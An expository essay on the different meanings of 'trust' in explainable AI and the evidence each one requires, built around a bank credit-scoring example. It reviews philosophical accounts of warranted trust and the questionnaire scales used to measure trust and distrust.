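# The meanings of trust in explainable AI and the evidence each meaning requires

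## What people mean when they say they trust a model

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of AI models understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them. Researchers in the field have often cited trust as a reason for this work. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) called it universally agreed that interpretability is a key element of trust in AI models. Lipton (2016) had already asked what "trust" means in such claims, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, and found several largely unrelated answers.

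### Models, tests and explanations

In this field, a model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to past examples. Suppose a bank wants to score loan applications. It gathers the records of 100,000 past borrowers, each showing what the bank knew when the person applied (income, debts, number of late payments, age of accounts) and what happened afterwards. The bank chooses to predict whether a borrower will fall 90 or more days behind on any debt within the next eight quarters, which is the outcome conventional credit scores target, according to *Credit Scores* (2024). A training algorithm then adjusts the function until its outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as it can. Given a new application, the finished model estimates the probability of default as a number between 0 and 1. The bank then applies a decision rule, such as refusing anyone who scores above 0.08.

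The model might simply have memorised its examples. To check, the bank sets aside 20,000 records at random before training and scores them afterwards. If the model does much worse on these held-out records than on the training records, it has not learned anything general. Suppose it does well: of the held-out borrowers who scored near 5%, about 5% defaulted, and the other scores hold up similarly. (Plain accuracy would be a poor measure here. If 95% of borrowers repay, a model that approves everybody is 95% accurate.)

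A random split is a limited test because the held-out records resemble the training records in every respect, including the misleading ones. The later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of a set of images in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier could learn to label everything orange a basketball and still score highly on held-out images, but it would mislabel an actual orange. Researchers call a feature a shortcut when it predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with the task.

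The orange is a small case of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it meets in use. Much bigger shifts have occurred in lending. Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers*, trained a default model on American mortgages from the second quarter of 2006 and applied it to mortgages from the same quarter of 2010, after the financial crisis. The overall default rate had dropped from 2.88% to 0.58%, mainly because banks had stopped lending to risky applicants. Among borrowers with credit scores below 706, it had dropped from 6.36% to 2.77%. The model still underestimated this group's risk, predicting a rate of 2.4%, about 13% below the real one, because borrowers with the same recorded details had become riskier. The pandemic also caused a shift. In the Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance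 of machine learning models* (2021), about 35% of the banks surveyed reported that Covid had hurt their models' performance, though the survey recorded the damage only as small or large.

The bank also has to decide how much of its model people should be able to follow. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to trace the path from application to score. One example is a table that deducts a set number of points for each late payment. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, uses logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum of the applicant's features, and Lipton notes that the company gives interpretability as a reason. The alternative is to train a model too complicated to trace, often called a black box, and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of each output that a separate method (or the model itself) produces afterward. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro,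 Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents one such method, LIME. It makes many altered copies of an application, records the model's score for each, and fits a weighted sum to those scores, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. They might show that late payments pushed this applicant's risk up and a long account history pushed it down. An explanation that scores the inputs like this is called a feature attribution.

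A post-hoc explanation is a second model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that it cannot agree with the original everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the original. But interpretable models and post-hoc explanations overlap. The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* points out that if you multiply each feature in a linear model by its weight and subtract the average effect, you have computed Shapley values, a standard post-hoc attribution. Linear models are also usually classed as interpretable, but a weighted sum with thousands of terms is hard for a person to follow.

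### Belief, property and behaviour

Much confusion about trust comes from using one word for a belief, a property and a behaviour. Trust is a person's belief that a model will do some stated thing, held while something is at stake for that person. Trustworthiness is the model's actual ability to do that thing, whatever anyone believes. Reliance is behaviour: following, adjusting or ignoring the model's output when making a decision. (Some philosophical accounts call the stated thing a contract, and call trust warranted when the model's real ability is what causes it.)

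People who say they trust an AI tool may mean that it performs well, that they could fall back on it when unsure, that it is in some way sincere or good, or just that they use it (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026, *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*). Any of these can be true without the others. A bank's staff may be suspicious of a reliable model. If the bank forbids them to override a model's score, even a loan officer who thinks the model is rubbish relies on it completely. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) gives this kind of forced reliance as one reason to measure reliance separately from trust. There is some evidence that people's reliance differs from the trust they report. In a cross-cultural study cited by Everett and colleagues, still a preprint, participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones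 but shifted their judgements by a similar amount after hearing from either.

### Lipton's question

Lipton inferred that people who ask for interpretations when they already have test scores must want something the scores leave out. If trust were simply confidence that a model will perform well, he argued, a sufficiently accurate model would be demonstrably trustworthy and interpretability "would serve no purpose". The bank could then rely on its held-out result alone, which requires only the model's predictions and the true outcomes and is as easy to compute for a black box as for a table of points.

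Trust in a model might be a feeling. A person may be more at ease with a model they understand well, even if the understanding has no obvious use. Trust might also mean confidence that the model will perform well on the real objectives and in real conditions, where these differ from the ones in training. Lipton gives the example of a model that forecasts crime to help a police force allocate its officers. One might trust its forecasts to be accurate without trusting it to account for racial bias in the training data, or for its own effect in sending even more officers to neighbourhoods that are already over-policed. Lipton also mentions being comfortable with handing over control to a model, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many.

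*Trust in AI* (2022) accepts the first half of the argument but drops interpretability, arguing that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and bettors trust chess experts on their past results. This seems right as long as past results are a good guide to future ones. A heart trace taken today comes from much the same sort of heart as one taken last year, but a loan application made in a recession comes from a different economy, and the bank's test result does not show how well the model will work there. Rudin and colleagues make this point against black boxes, arguing that without knowing how a model makes its predictions, it is much harder to detect whether it will generalise beyond its dataset. In their account, an interpretable model lets people decide whether to trust it, but understanding it does not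 necessarily produce trust. An officer who reads the table of points may find something absurd in it and decide not to trust the model.

In the same year as Lipton's paper, Ribeiro and colleagues made a different distinction, between trusting a prediction and trusting a model. A user trusts a prediction when they are willing to act on it, and trusts a model when they expect it to behave reasonably once deployed. At the bank, the loan officer with one file must decide whether to trust the prediction, while the head of credit must decide whether to trust the model enough to install the system. Their answers can differ, because a good model can give a bad score when somebody has mistyped the applicant's income, and a bad model can still be right about an easy case.

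Ribeiro and colleagues thought accuracy on held-out data was not enough reason for someone like the head of credit to trust a model, partly because of data leakage, where the training and test data contain a signal that will be missing in use. They cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was heavily correlated with the diagnosis. The equivalent in lending would be a field recording calls from the collections department, which staff fill in only after a borrower has stopped paying. A model that relied on this field would be very accurate on held-out records but fail on new applicants, for whom the field is always empty. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed explanations as a way to catch such faults and ran experiments to test whether people could catch them this way.

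A decade later, the meaning of the word is still changing. In *From Interpretability to Control*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) classified all 144 proceedings papers from six years of a workshop on trustworthy language technology. They report that in 2021 and 2022 trust mostly meant being able to audit a model's decisions. After the first high-impact chat models, it also came to mean reliability across differently worded prompts, and by 2025 and 2026 it meant control over how a model behaves under attack. Nine papers dealt with explainability in the first two years, two in 2025, and thirteen in 2026. These findings cover only one workshop, and the final counts use one author's labels, which were checked against those of two language models. Still, a reader who assumes "trust" means the same thing in a 2021 paper and a 2026 paper will probably misread one of them.

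### Seven questions about one loan model

Most of what these writers mean by trust falls into seven senses. Each corresponds to a question that someone dealing with the bank's model could reasonably ask.

| Sense of trust | Question about the loan model |
|---|---|
| Comfort | Does the loan officer feel at ease using it? |
| Predictability | Can the officer tell in advance roughly what score an application will get? |
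| Readiness to act on an output | Is the officer prepared to refuse this applicant because of this score? |
| Belief in the explanation | If the refusal letter blames late payments, did late payments really raise the score? |
| Reliability under distribution shift | Will the scores still be right in a recession, or in a city where the bank has never lent? |
| Confidence that the model pursues the right goal | Is avoiding default what the bank, its customers and the law want the model to select for? |
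| Confidence in its development | Did the people who built it use sound data, test it properly and report what they found? |

Comfort differs from the other meanings because it is a feeling and need not involve any belief about what the model will do. An officer may feel at ease with a model because its new screen looks like the old one. People do mean comfort when they say they trust a model, though often mixed with other things. One respondent to the survey behind *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025) described trust as both believing that a person is honest and harmless and believing that a thing is "safe and reliable".

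Predictability is a more definite meaning of trust. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) define perceived predictability as the user's feeling of being able to foresee what a system will do. They asked 20 crowdworkers what it meant to understand an AI system, and most brought up prediction unprompted. Predictability is easy to confuse with accuracy. A model that refuses every applicant under 25 is perfectly predictable and may be very inaccurate about who repays. Equally accurate systems can also differ in how predictable they are. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compares several with the same expected performance, 62.5%, and some are much easier to anticipate than others because of where their failures occur. If nearly all of the loan model's mistakes concern self-employed applicants, the officer can learn to check those files by hand, but if the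 same number of mistakes are scattered at random, the officer can't learn which files to check.

Ribeiro and colleagues use "trust in a prediction" to mean readiness to act on it. This readiness depends on the stakes as well as the model, so a loan officer might refuse a small overdraft on a score of 0.10 but want a second opinion before refusing a mortgage on the same score. It comes before reliance, which is actually acting on the score.

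Trust in a model's explanation can be misplaced even when its scores are excellent. For example, a letter explaining a credit decision may cite late payments when the model relied on the applicant's postcode. Rudin goes further, arguing that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, one cannot trust the explanations, and thus cannot trust the black box either. The second step holds only for some senses of trust. Someone who wants to know whether the model discriminates by postcode can no longer use the explanations to check, but someone who wants only accurate default rates is unaffected because a false letter does not change the scores.

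Accurate scores this year do not guarantee reliability under distribution shift, as the 2006 mortgage model showed. Even without a crisis, using a model can change the data. Lipton notes that people can improve their debt ratio, one of the inputs to a credit score, by asking for higher credit limits without changing their spending. This raises their scores without making them more able to repay. If enough applicants do this, the pattern the model learned no longer holds.

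A model could satisfy all of that and still have the wrong goal. The loan model has no motives, and its goal is just the outcome the bank fitted it to predict. By that measure, a borrower who skips meals to make every payment counts as a success, and so does using a postcode that predicts default well but also correlates with race. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes a similar distinction for more conversational systems between competence trust, which is trust that an assistant has the skills for its task, and alignment trust, which is trust that the assistant or its developers have the right motives.

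The same work lists developers, including corporations, researchers and states, as objects of trust separate from the assistant. Confidence in development is confidence in how these developers acted. Their conduct doesn't settle whether the model works, since a careful team can build a loan model that fails in the next recession and a careless team can happen to build a good one. But a loan applicant, who will never see the model or its test results, may be able to judge only the developers' conduct.

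## Philosophical and formal accounts of when trust is justified

A loan officer can hold any of these beliefs for good or bad reasons. Most accounts of which reasons are good build on two older definitions of trust, one from management research and one from automation research.

### Trust in people and trust in machines

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which is about people at work, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. A manager who rechecks every figure in an employee's report does not need to trust the employee. In the model, people trust those they believe have ability, benevolence and integrity, and this trust leads them to take risks.

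In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See adapted the idea to machines. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They sorted its grounds into performance (what the automation does and how well), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). The loan model's record of predicting defaults bears on its performance, and a readable table of points shows its process. Its purpose might be to find people who will repay, or people who will pay a lot of late fees. Lee and See thought trust guides people's reliance on automation when it is too complex to understand completely. Their work is therefore a slightly awkward foundation for explainable AI, which tries to build trust through understanding.

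Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness, while Lee and See define it as an attitude. The two can differ when there is risk. An officer may think well of the model but be unwilling to rely on it for a large mortgage. Readiness to act on an output is therefore close to Mayer and colleagues' definition, while predictability and reliability better fit Lee and See's.

Some philosophers deny that anyone can trust software. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) describes accounts on which trust requires the trusted party to have the right motives. On another account, I rely on you when I predict that you will do something, but trust you when I judge that you ought to. "Reliance" here means counting on something, as one counts on a chair, rather than following a model's output. People do not seem to talk the way these accounts recommend. In a preprint that Everett and colleagues describe,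 participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Much of this dispute is about the word "trust", since the officer's belief can be well or badly founded whatever we call it. But the philosophers are right that a loan model has no good will, so anyone who trusts in good will must be trusting the people behind the model.

### Risk and contracts

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, turned these ideas into explicit conditions. They start from the premise that trust requires risk, meaning that the user must think a bad result for them from using the model is possible but not certain. In credit scoring, one of their examples, the loan officer risks lending to someone who will default, and the applicant risks being refused a loan they deserve.

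Much research does not meet this condition. Jacovi and colleagues sorted seven datasets from ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of language models, by how long the texts take to read and how serious a mistake would be. Only two or three had long enough texts and serious enough consequences for trust to be a meaningful question. In one of these, the task was to decide from a clinical trial report whether the treatment had an effect. If participants can see the right answer immediately and lose nothing by getting it wrong, asking whether they trust the model measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. Reading time is a crude measure of how much people depend on a model, and Jacovi and colleagues accept that even an easy task may require trust if the stakes are high.

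Following the philosophers Hawley and Tallant, they also hold that trust is always trust in a contract. The contract can concern anything useful, such as accuracy, privacy or not discriminating by race, and it includes the context. "Accurate for salaried applicants in an ordinary year" and "accurate in a recession" are different contracts, and a model may fulfill only one of them. They point to the European Commission's guidelines on trustworthy AI for a list of contracts worth having. They want developers to state which contracts a model fulfills, because users may otherwise assume one that the developer never intended. Most of the seven senses of trust can be written as contracts. Comfort can't, because an officer who merely feels at ease has not specified what would count as a failure by the model.

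Jacovi and colleagues use a model with 50% accuracy to show why the contract matters. On a yes-or-no question, the model does no better than a coin toss overall, but it can still be useful if its errors follow a pattern that the user knows. To put invented numbers on their example, suppose the model judges 1,000 loan applications, half from salaried people and half from the self-employed, and is right about 400 of the salaried applicants but only 100 of the self-employed. If an explanation reveals this pattern to a loan officer, the officer can use the answers for salaried applicants, which are right 80% of the time, and ignore or even reverse the others, which are wrong 80% of the time. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones, rather than expecting good performance overall.

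The explanation let the officer narrow the contract from being right about applicants in general, which the model could not do, to being right about salaried applicants, which it could. It did not make the model more accurate. The officer could have found the same pattern without seeing how the model worked, by sorting the held-out records by type of employment. An explanation would be more useful if nobody had thought to sort the records that way, or if the bank had too few self-employed borrowers on file for the pattern to show.

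### When trust is warranted

Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the model's ability to keep the contract would also change the trust. They illustrate this with a visual interface. Suppose the loan model's supplier had a large budget, which paid for both a good model and an attractive interface, and the officer trusts the model because of the interface. Even if the model always keeps its contract, the trust is unwarranted, because the officer would trust the model just as much if it were damaged and the interface stayed the same. Jacovi and colleagues cite a case of this kind from Ghassemi and colleagues, in which an interface raised doctors' confidence without significantly raising their accuracy.

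Warranted trust has two sources in this account. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's reasoning. The user must understand how the model really reasons, and that reasoning must match what the user already thinks good reasoning is. A layperson may be able to trace every branch of a small decision tree for a specialist task and still gain no intrinsic trust, because they don't know what a good tree would look like. The user's expectations can be very modest, for example that the number of commas in a text should not affect the decision.

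Intrinsic trust depends on these expectations being correct. An officer who wrongly believes that tenants are bad borrowers will be reassured to see the model penalise tenants. Jacovi and colleagues count an expectation as relevant only if it helps to uphold the contract, so this officer's trust would not qualify. But the officer cannot tell this from the explanation. Somebody would have to check whether tenants default more often than other borrowers.

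Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour. Here the model must be trustworthy and the evaluation must be trustworthy too, meaning that a model could pass it only by being able to keep the contract. The evidence may be an expert's opinion, records of the model in use, or a test set. For the last two, Jacovi and colleagues list three assumptions. At the bank, they amount to these:

- The records are correct and represent the people whom the model will score.
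- The relation between applicants' details and repayment will hardly change over time.
- Falling 90 days behind within eight quarters is a fair measure of what the bank wants to avoid.

A random held-out set cannot establish the second or third of these. A test set built to target one contract can do more. For example, equal performance on two large, well-chosen groups of people of different races is some reason to trust the model not to discriminate. The bank would still have to define discrimination, because there are several formal measures of fairness and no model can satisfy them all.

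### Measuring trust, changing the model, measuring again

To test whether trust is warranted under the causal definition, Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring people's trust in a model, changing how trustworthy the model is, and measuring their trust again. The experimenter might make the model worse, improve it, or replace it with a system that is always right. The more trust changes in response, the more of it was warranted.

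Suppose the bank's officers rate, from 0 to 100, their confidence in the model's scores for self-employed applicants. The bank then scrambles those scores in a training exercise, leaving the screen and everything else unchanged. If the average rating falls from 70 to 30, most of the officers' trust depended on how well the model worked. If it stays at 70, their trust depended on something else.

In practice, the test works only if the change to the model affects the evidence people use. An officer who judges the model by how its borrowers turn out may have to wait two years to see a default, so an experiment that lasts an afternoon would wrongly classify this officer's trust as unwarranted. The same would happen to an officer who trusts the model because a competent auditor tested it last month. To test that officer's trust, the experimenter would have to damage the model before the audit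 and see whether the auditor's report changed. The test also measures how responsive trust is, not whether its level is right. Officers can promptly lower their ratings when a model gets worse and still be overconfident both before and after the change. Jacovi and colleagues themselves said that methods for evaluating warranted trust were underdeveloped.

A fall in trust can be a good result. Jacovi and colleagues define distrust as the belief that a model will not keep its contract, which is different from having no belief either way. Distrust is warranted when the model's actual inability to keep the contract causes it. The officer who learned where the 50% model goes wrong had warranted distrust in its answers about self-employed applicants, and only this distrust made the model usable. Jacovi and colleagues therefore revise the usual aim of explainable AI so that explanations should increase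 trust in models that deserve it and distrust in models that do not. If a study finds that explanations reduced trust, this is evidence that they failed only if the study also shows that the model deserved more trust.

Jacovi and colleagues treat confidence in a model's development as trust between people, to which they think their causal definition of "warranted" does not apply. *Trust in AI* notes that when a company uses a model on someone, both have to decide whether to trust the model, and the person also has to decide whether to trust the company. The person can trust the model without trusting the company. The paper gives the example that a country can be confident that another country's nuclear weapons work as advertised without trusting how that country will use them. Similarly, a loan applicant might accept that the bank's model is accurate but suspect that the bank will use it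 to find desperate people to overcharge.

### The case for relying on past performance

If extrinsic evidence can warrant trust, explanations may be unnecessary. Medicine offers the best precedents for doing without them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the plausible theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Defenders of black boxes in medicine conclude that careful testing matters more than explanation, and that patients will suffer if doctors choose less accurate models because they are easier to understand. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues against this view, which it reports under the name "lethal prejudice".

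Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, gave the case for past performance a philosophical basis, which they call computational reliabilism. Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that usually leads to true beliefs. They imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in believing its results because it is reliable, even if nobody can follow how it works. Staff can judge whether it is reliable from four indicators:

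- Developers have compared its results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Its results do not depend on some artificial feature of the model.
- It has a history of successful use.
- Experts have examined and approved it.

Durán and Jongsma add that reliability depends on where a system is used. They note that IBM's Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

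Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot solve the problem of opacity. Suppose a second algorithm produces a heat map to explain the first. A doctor needs some reason to believe the heat map, but the second algorithm may be just as opaque and may ignore variables that matter. Explaining it would take a third algorithm, and so on. This is a good argument against accepting a heat map merely because it looks convincing. It is weaker when someone can check the explanation by changing the inputs and watching the output. It does not apply to interpretable models, which, as Rudin argues, supply their own explanations. Durán and Jongsma also seem to contradict themselves, saying that computational reliabilism does not require transparency but later calling transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing an algorithm's reliability.

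More recent versions of the theory define "reliable" more carefully. *Beyond transparency* (2025) defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time, and requires its makers to have specified, coded and maintained it using diverse indicators, including expert skills and cultures of research. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) holds that a person may accept an output as adequate for a task only if the algorithm is reliable for that task. It also proposes complementarity as an indicator, meaning that a person and a model do better together than either does alone. Naming the task is an improvement because a loan model that approves everybody is right most of the time but useless for finding the borrowers who will default.

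*Trust in AI* goes furthest, and presents its conclusion almost as a theorem. It defines a contract as the combination of a kind of data, a set of tasks, and a rule for deciding whether the model succeeded. The model's trustworthiness is the conditional probability P(S = 1 | B), where S is 1 if the model keeps the contract and B is all the available evidence about its behaviour. The paper also ranks people's access to a model. At level 0 they do not know that it exists, at level 1 they can see some inputs and outputs, at level 2 they can run it whenever they like, and at level 3 they can also see how it works. Because a contract concerns only what the model does with its inputs, the paper concludes that someone at level 2 can test any contract without level 3 access. Seeing how a complicated model works is also not enough to establish that it keeps a contract. Programmers run their code as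 well as reading it, and the computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned of bugs in a program that he had proved correct but not tried.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends largely on its definitions. Being able to run the model on any data helps only if you have the data, and the bank has no applications from the next recession. The paper deals with this by distinguishing estimation, where one can test the contract directly, from inference, where one has to reason from other evidence. It accepts that interpretability helps with inference, because interpretability can reveal faults with little or no new data. One of its examples is an image model that recognises chocolate sauce by the spoons in the picture. Once you know this, you can expect the model to fail on sauce without a spoon before you collect any photographs to test it. So the paper shows that explanation is not strictly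 necessary, though it may still be very useful.

The "lethal prejudice" argument has a different weakness. It assumes that interpretable models are less accurate, and Rudin denies that they usually are when the data consist of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, Rudin found that algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, whereas being able to interpret the results and correct the data led to significant improvements. Loan records are similar data, so a bank may lose little or no accuracy by using a table of points. For images and language the loss is likely to be greater, and *Trust in AI* notes that transparent models have not matched the best black boxes in many important applications. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues that even a real loss of accuracy might be worth accepting, because clinicians may prefer interpretable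 systems, and this gives designers a reason to build them. That reason concerns clinicians' comfort and readiness to act, and it doesn't make their trust warranted.

### What a track record leaves out

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, argues that reliability is too low a standard even for judging whether outputs are true. Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect Covid in X-rays, using positive and negative images from different collections. The model scores well partly because the collections differ in how much space appears above the patients' shoulders. Even if it keeps working reasonably well, its correct answers are partly luck. Vandenburgh compares this with reading the right time from a stopped clock, and with a legal puzzle about a bus crash. If one company runs 80% of a city's buses, it probably owned the bus that crashed, but a court should not hold it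 liable on that basis alone.

Vandenburgh argues that we lack knowledge in these cases, and that we should trust a model only if we are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. Knowledge requires safety, which means that the belief could not easily have been false. To check for safety, we consider slightly different situations in which we would hold the same belief, and ask whether it would still be true. A diagnosis that depends on how the patient stood fails this check. Interpretability matters on this view because it can reveal what an output depends on.

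Vandenburgh's standard suits a diagnosis better than a loan portfolio. The head of credit does not need to know whether any particular applicant will default. If 5% of the people who score 0.05 default, the bank can set profitable interest rates. But an applicant whom the bank refuses because people in the same postcode tend to default is in much the same position as the bus company. So a track record may be enough for the bank without giving this applicant any reason to accept the decision. A reliabilist could reply that robustness is already one of the four indicators. This would narrow the dispute, but the reliabilist would be conceding that a history of correct answers is not sufficient.

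Critics of reliabilism focus most on new conditions, where I would distinguish two kinds of change. Sometimes a model depends on a shortcut, like the space above the shoulders, and fails when the shortcut disappears. Someone who can see the model's reasoning may catch this in advance. In other cases the model uses sensible features but the world changes, as happened when the 2006 mortgage model scored borrowers in 2010. A perfectly readable table of points would have looked just as sensible in 2010 as in 2006. Neither past performance nor an explanation could have justified trust in that model's later scores.

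*Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (Kelly, 2026) offers a way to manage this risk without explanations. Kelly thinks explanations persuade clinicians to try a model, while validation should decide whether a hospital deploys it. The developer makes three promises: that the model's probabilities match real outcomes, that they do so for each relevant group of patients, and that the model will report greater uncertainty on unfamiliar data. The hospital checks the evidence every year and whenever the model or the patient population changes. If a promise does not hold, the hospital can order retraining or suspend the model.

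Nobody can guarantee that a model will be right in new conditions, so the third promise is that it will signal when it may be wrong. This works only if the new cases look different from those the model was trained on. The mortgage applications of 2010 may have looked much like the 2006 model's training data, so its uncertainty might not have risen. Checking its probabilities against real outcomes would have exposed the problem, but only after people had defaulted.

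A track record of accurate scores also does not support belief in the explanation. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) makes this point about conformal inference, a family of methods that attach a range of possible answers to each prediction and guarantee how often the range will contain the truth. The guarantee does not cover the explanations that come with the predictions. The paper argues that developers should certify both and specify the conditions under which each certificate holds.

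Durán and Jongsma accept that readiness to act on an algorithm's output requires more than justified belief in it. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups may believe the algorithm and put safety first. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) welcomed this distinction between justified belief and justified action in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, but still saw reasons to fear black boxes.

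Rudin gives a practical reason why understanding can matter at this stage. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, does not consider how serious the current crime is. A judge has to account for that separately, but may not do so without knowing it is missing. Similarly, when a loan applicant mentions a new job, a loan officer who doesn't know what the score already includes can't tell how far to adjust it. Rudin adds that COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1% of them, the chance of at least one error in a form is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. The model's performance on clean data is therefore a poor guide to its performance on those forms.

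Track records and explanations are both less useful for judging whether the model has the right goal. A record of accurate predictions shows that the model predicts default well, and an explanation may show that it uses postcodes to do so, but neither shows whether the bank ought to select borrowers by their likelihood of default. To judge that, people need to know what outcome the bank chose and then argue about the choice.

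Explanations may also be unavailable to some people who want them. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models explaining as a search through a network of knowledge for a path between what the explainer knows and what the listener already understands. The search can fail even if both communicate perfectly and want the same thing, and it may be harder for a more knowledgeable explainer. The paper concludes that people may always need to trust AI systems they cannot understand. Needing to trust a system would not make that trust warranted, since the need would exist whether or not the system worked.

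## Questionnaires that ask people how much they trust a model

The easiest way to find out whether loan officers trust a model is to ask them, and most researchers do. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman and colleagues, 2018) describes an older questionnaire with only two questions, "Do you trust it?" and "Are you prepared to rely on it?" The second question is fairly clear, since it concerns readiness to act on an output, but the first could refer to any of the seven senses of trust, and the researcher will not know which one the officer had in mind.

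### Building and checking a scale

Longer questionnaires, called scales, cover several aspects of trust. Respondents mark how strongly they agree with each of a set of statements, or items, and researchers average the answers into a score. The most popular scale in AI research is one that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems. It has twelve items, with answers from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven items express trust, for example confidence in the system, and five express distrust. To get a single score, researchers reverse the distrust answers before averaging, so that a 6 becomes a 2. Many also replace "the system" with "the AI" in the items, and few check whether the new version still works.

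Hoffman and colleagues designed a trust scale for explainable AI. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) used a version with eight items. The item "The outputs of the [tool] are very predictable" is about predictability. "I am wary of the [tool]", which comes from the Jian scale, is mostly about comfort, because people can be wary without being able to say what might go wrong. An item about feeling safe to rely on the tool mixes comfort with readiness to act. Another item, about how quickly the tool works, fits none of the seven senses.

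None of the eight items concerns whether the explanations are true, whether the model has the right goal, or whether its developers did careful work. The item closest to addressing distribution shift is the statement that one can count on the tool to be correct all the time. A bank that gave its officers this scale would therefore learn little or nothing about four of the seven kinds of trust.

Other scales fill some of these gaps. Schuff and colleagues built one for perceived predictability. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025) gave 196 participants a separate scale about the explanation, with items such as "This explanation of how the machine learner works seems complete." This scale comes closer to measuring belief in the explanation, although an explanation can seem complete and still be false.

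To check a scale, researchers usually start with its internal consistency, the degree to which people who agree with one item also agree with the others. The standard measure is Cronbach's alpha. If the items vary by similar amounts, it depends only on the number of items, k, and the average correlation between them, r:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Scharowski and colleagues tested the Jian scale and found an alpha of 0.94 for the seven trust items and 0.88 for the five distrust items. These values correspond to average correlations between the items of about 0.7 and 0.6. Researchers usually call an alpha above 0.8 good, but alpha rises with the number of items, and ten items with an average correlation of only 0.3 would reach 0.81. A high alpha also doesn't show that the items measure trust. A user who likes the model's new screen may agree with all of them for that reason.

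A more informative test is whether the scores change when the system does. Scharowski and colleagues showed each of 1,485 people in the United States a video of a chatbot and a video of a self-driving car. Each person saw one system work well and the other fail. The failing chatbot answered that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. The failing car did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian. The trust items averaged 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, and 4.10 for the good car and 2.06 for the bad one.

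This resembles the test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed for warranted trust. The Jian scale did well, but anyone could see these failures, whereas a loan officer looking at a wrong score usually can't tell that it is wrong.

### One dimension or two

Researchers who reverse the scores for distrust questions assume that distrust is the opposite of trust. Jian and colleagues' data supported this assumption, with a correlation of about −0.95 between trust and distrust ratings, but most later studies have not. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of such measures, describes a 2008 analysis in which two related factors explained people's answers about automation better than one. Scharowski and colleagues found the same for AI, with a correlation of −0.70 between trust and distrust. On a fit index where 0.95 or more is good, their one-factor model scored 0.887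 and their two-factor model scored 0.952, though the two-factor model failed another of their criteria.

Combining trust and distrust into one score can hide an officer's mixed views. An officer who has learned that the loan model is good on salaried applicants and bad on self-employed ones might give a 6 to every trust item and a 6 to every distrust item. After the distrust ratings are flipped, the average is 4.3. A new officer who knows nothing about the model and answers 4 throughout gets 4.0, almost the same score as the well-informed officer. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting trust and distrust separately, which would give these officers very different results.

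It is less certain that trust and distrust are separate dimensions. All the distrust items in the Jian scale are negative, and people sometimes misread or skip negative statements, so the wording alone can produce a second factor. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this but think theory and other evidence favour two dimensions. For example, positive mood had a correlation of 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust. If the two were exact opposites, the second correlation would be −0.41. However, people who tend to choose high numbers regardless of the statement could also produce this pattern. Reporting two scores is sensible either way, since researchers can combine them later.

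### What explanations do to the scores

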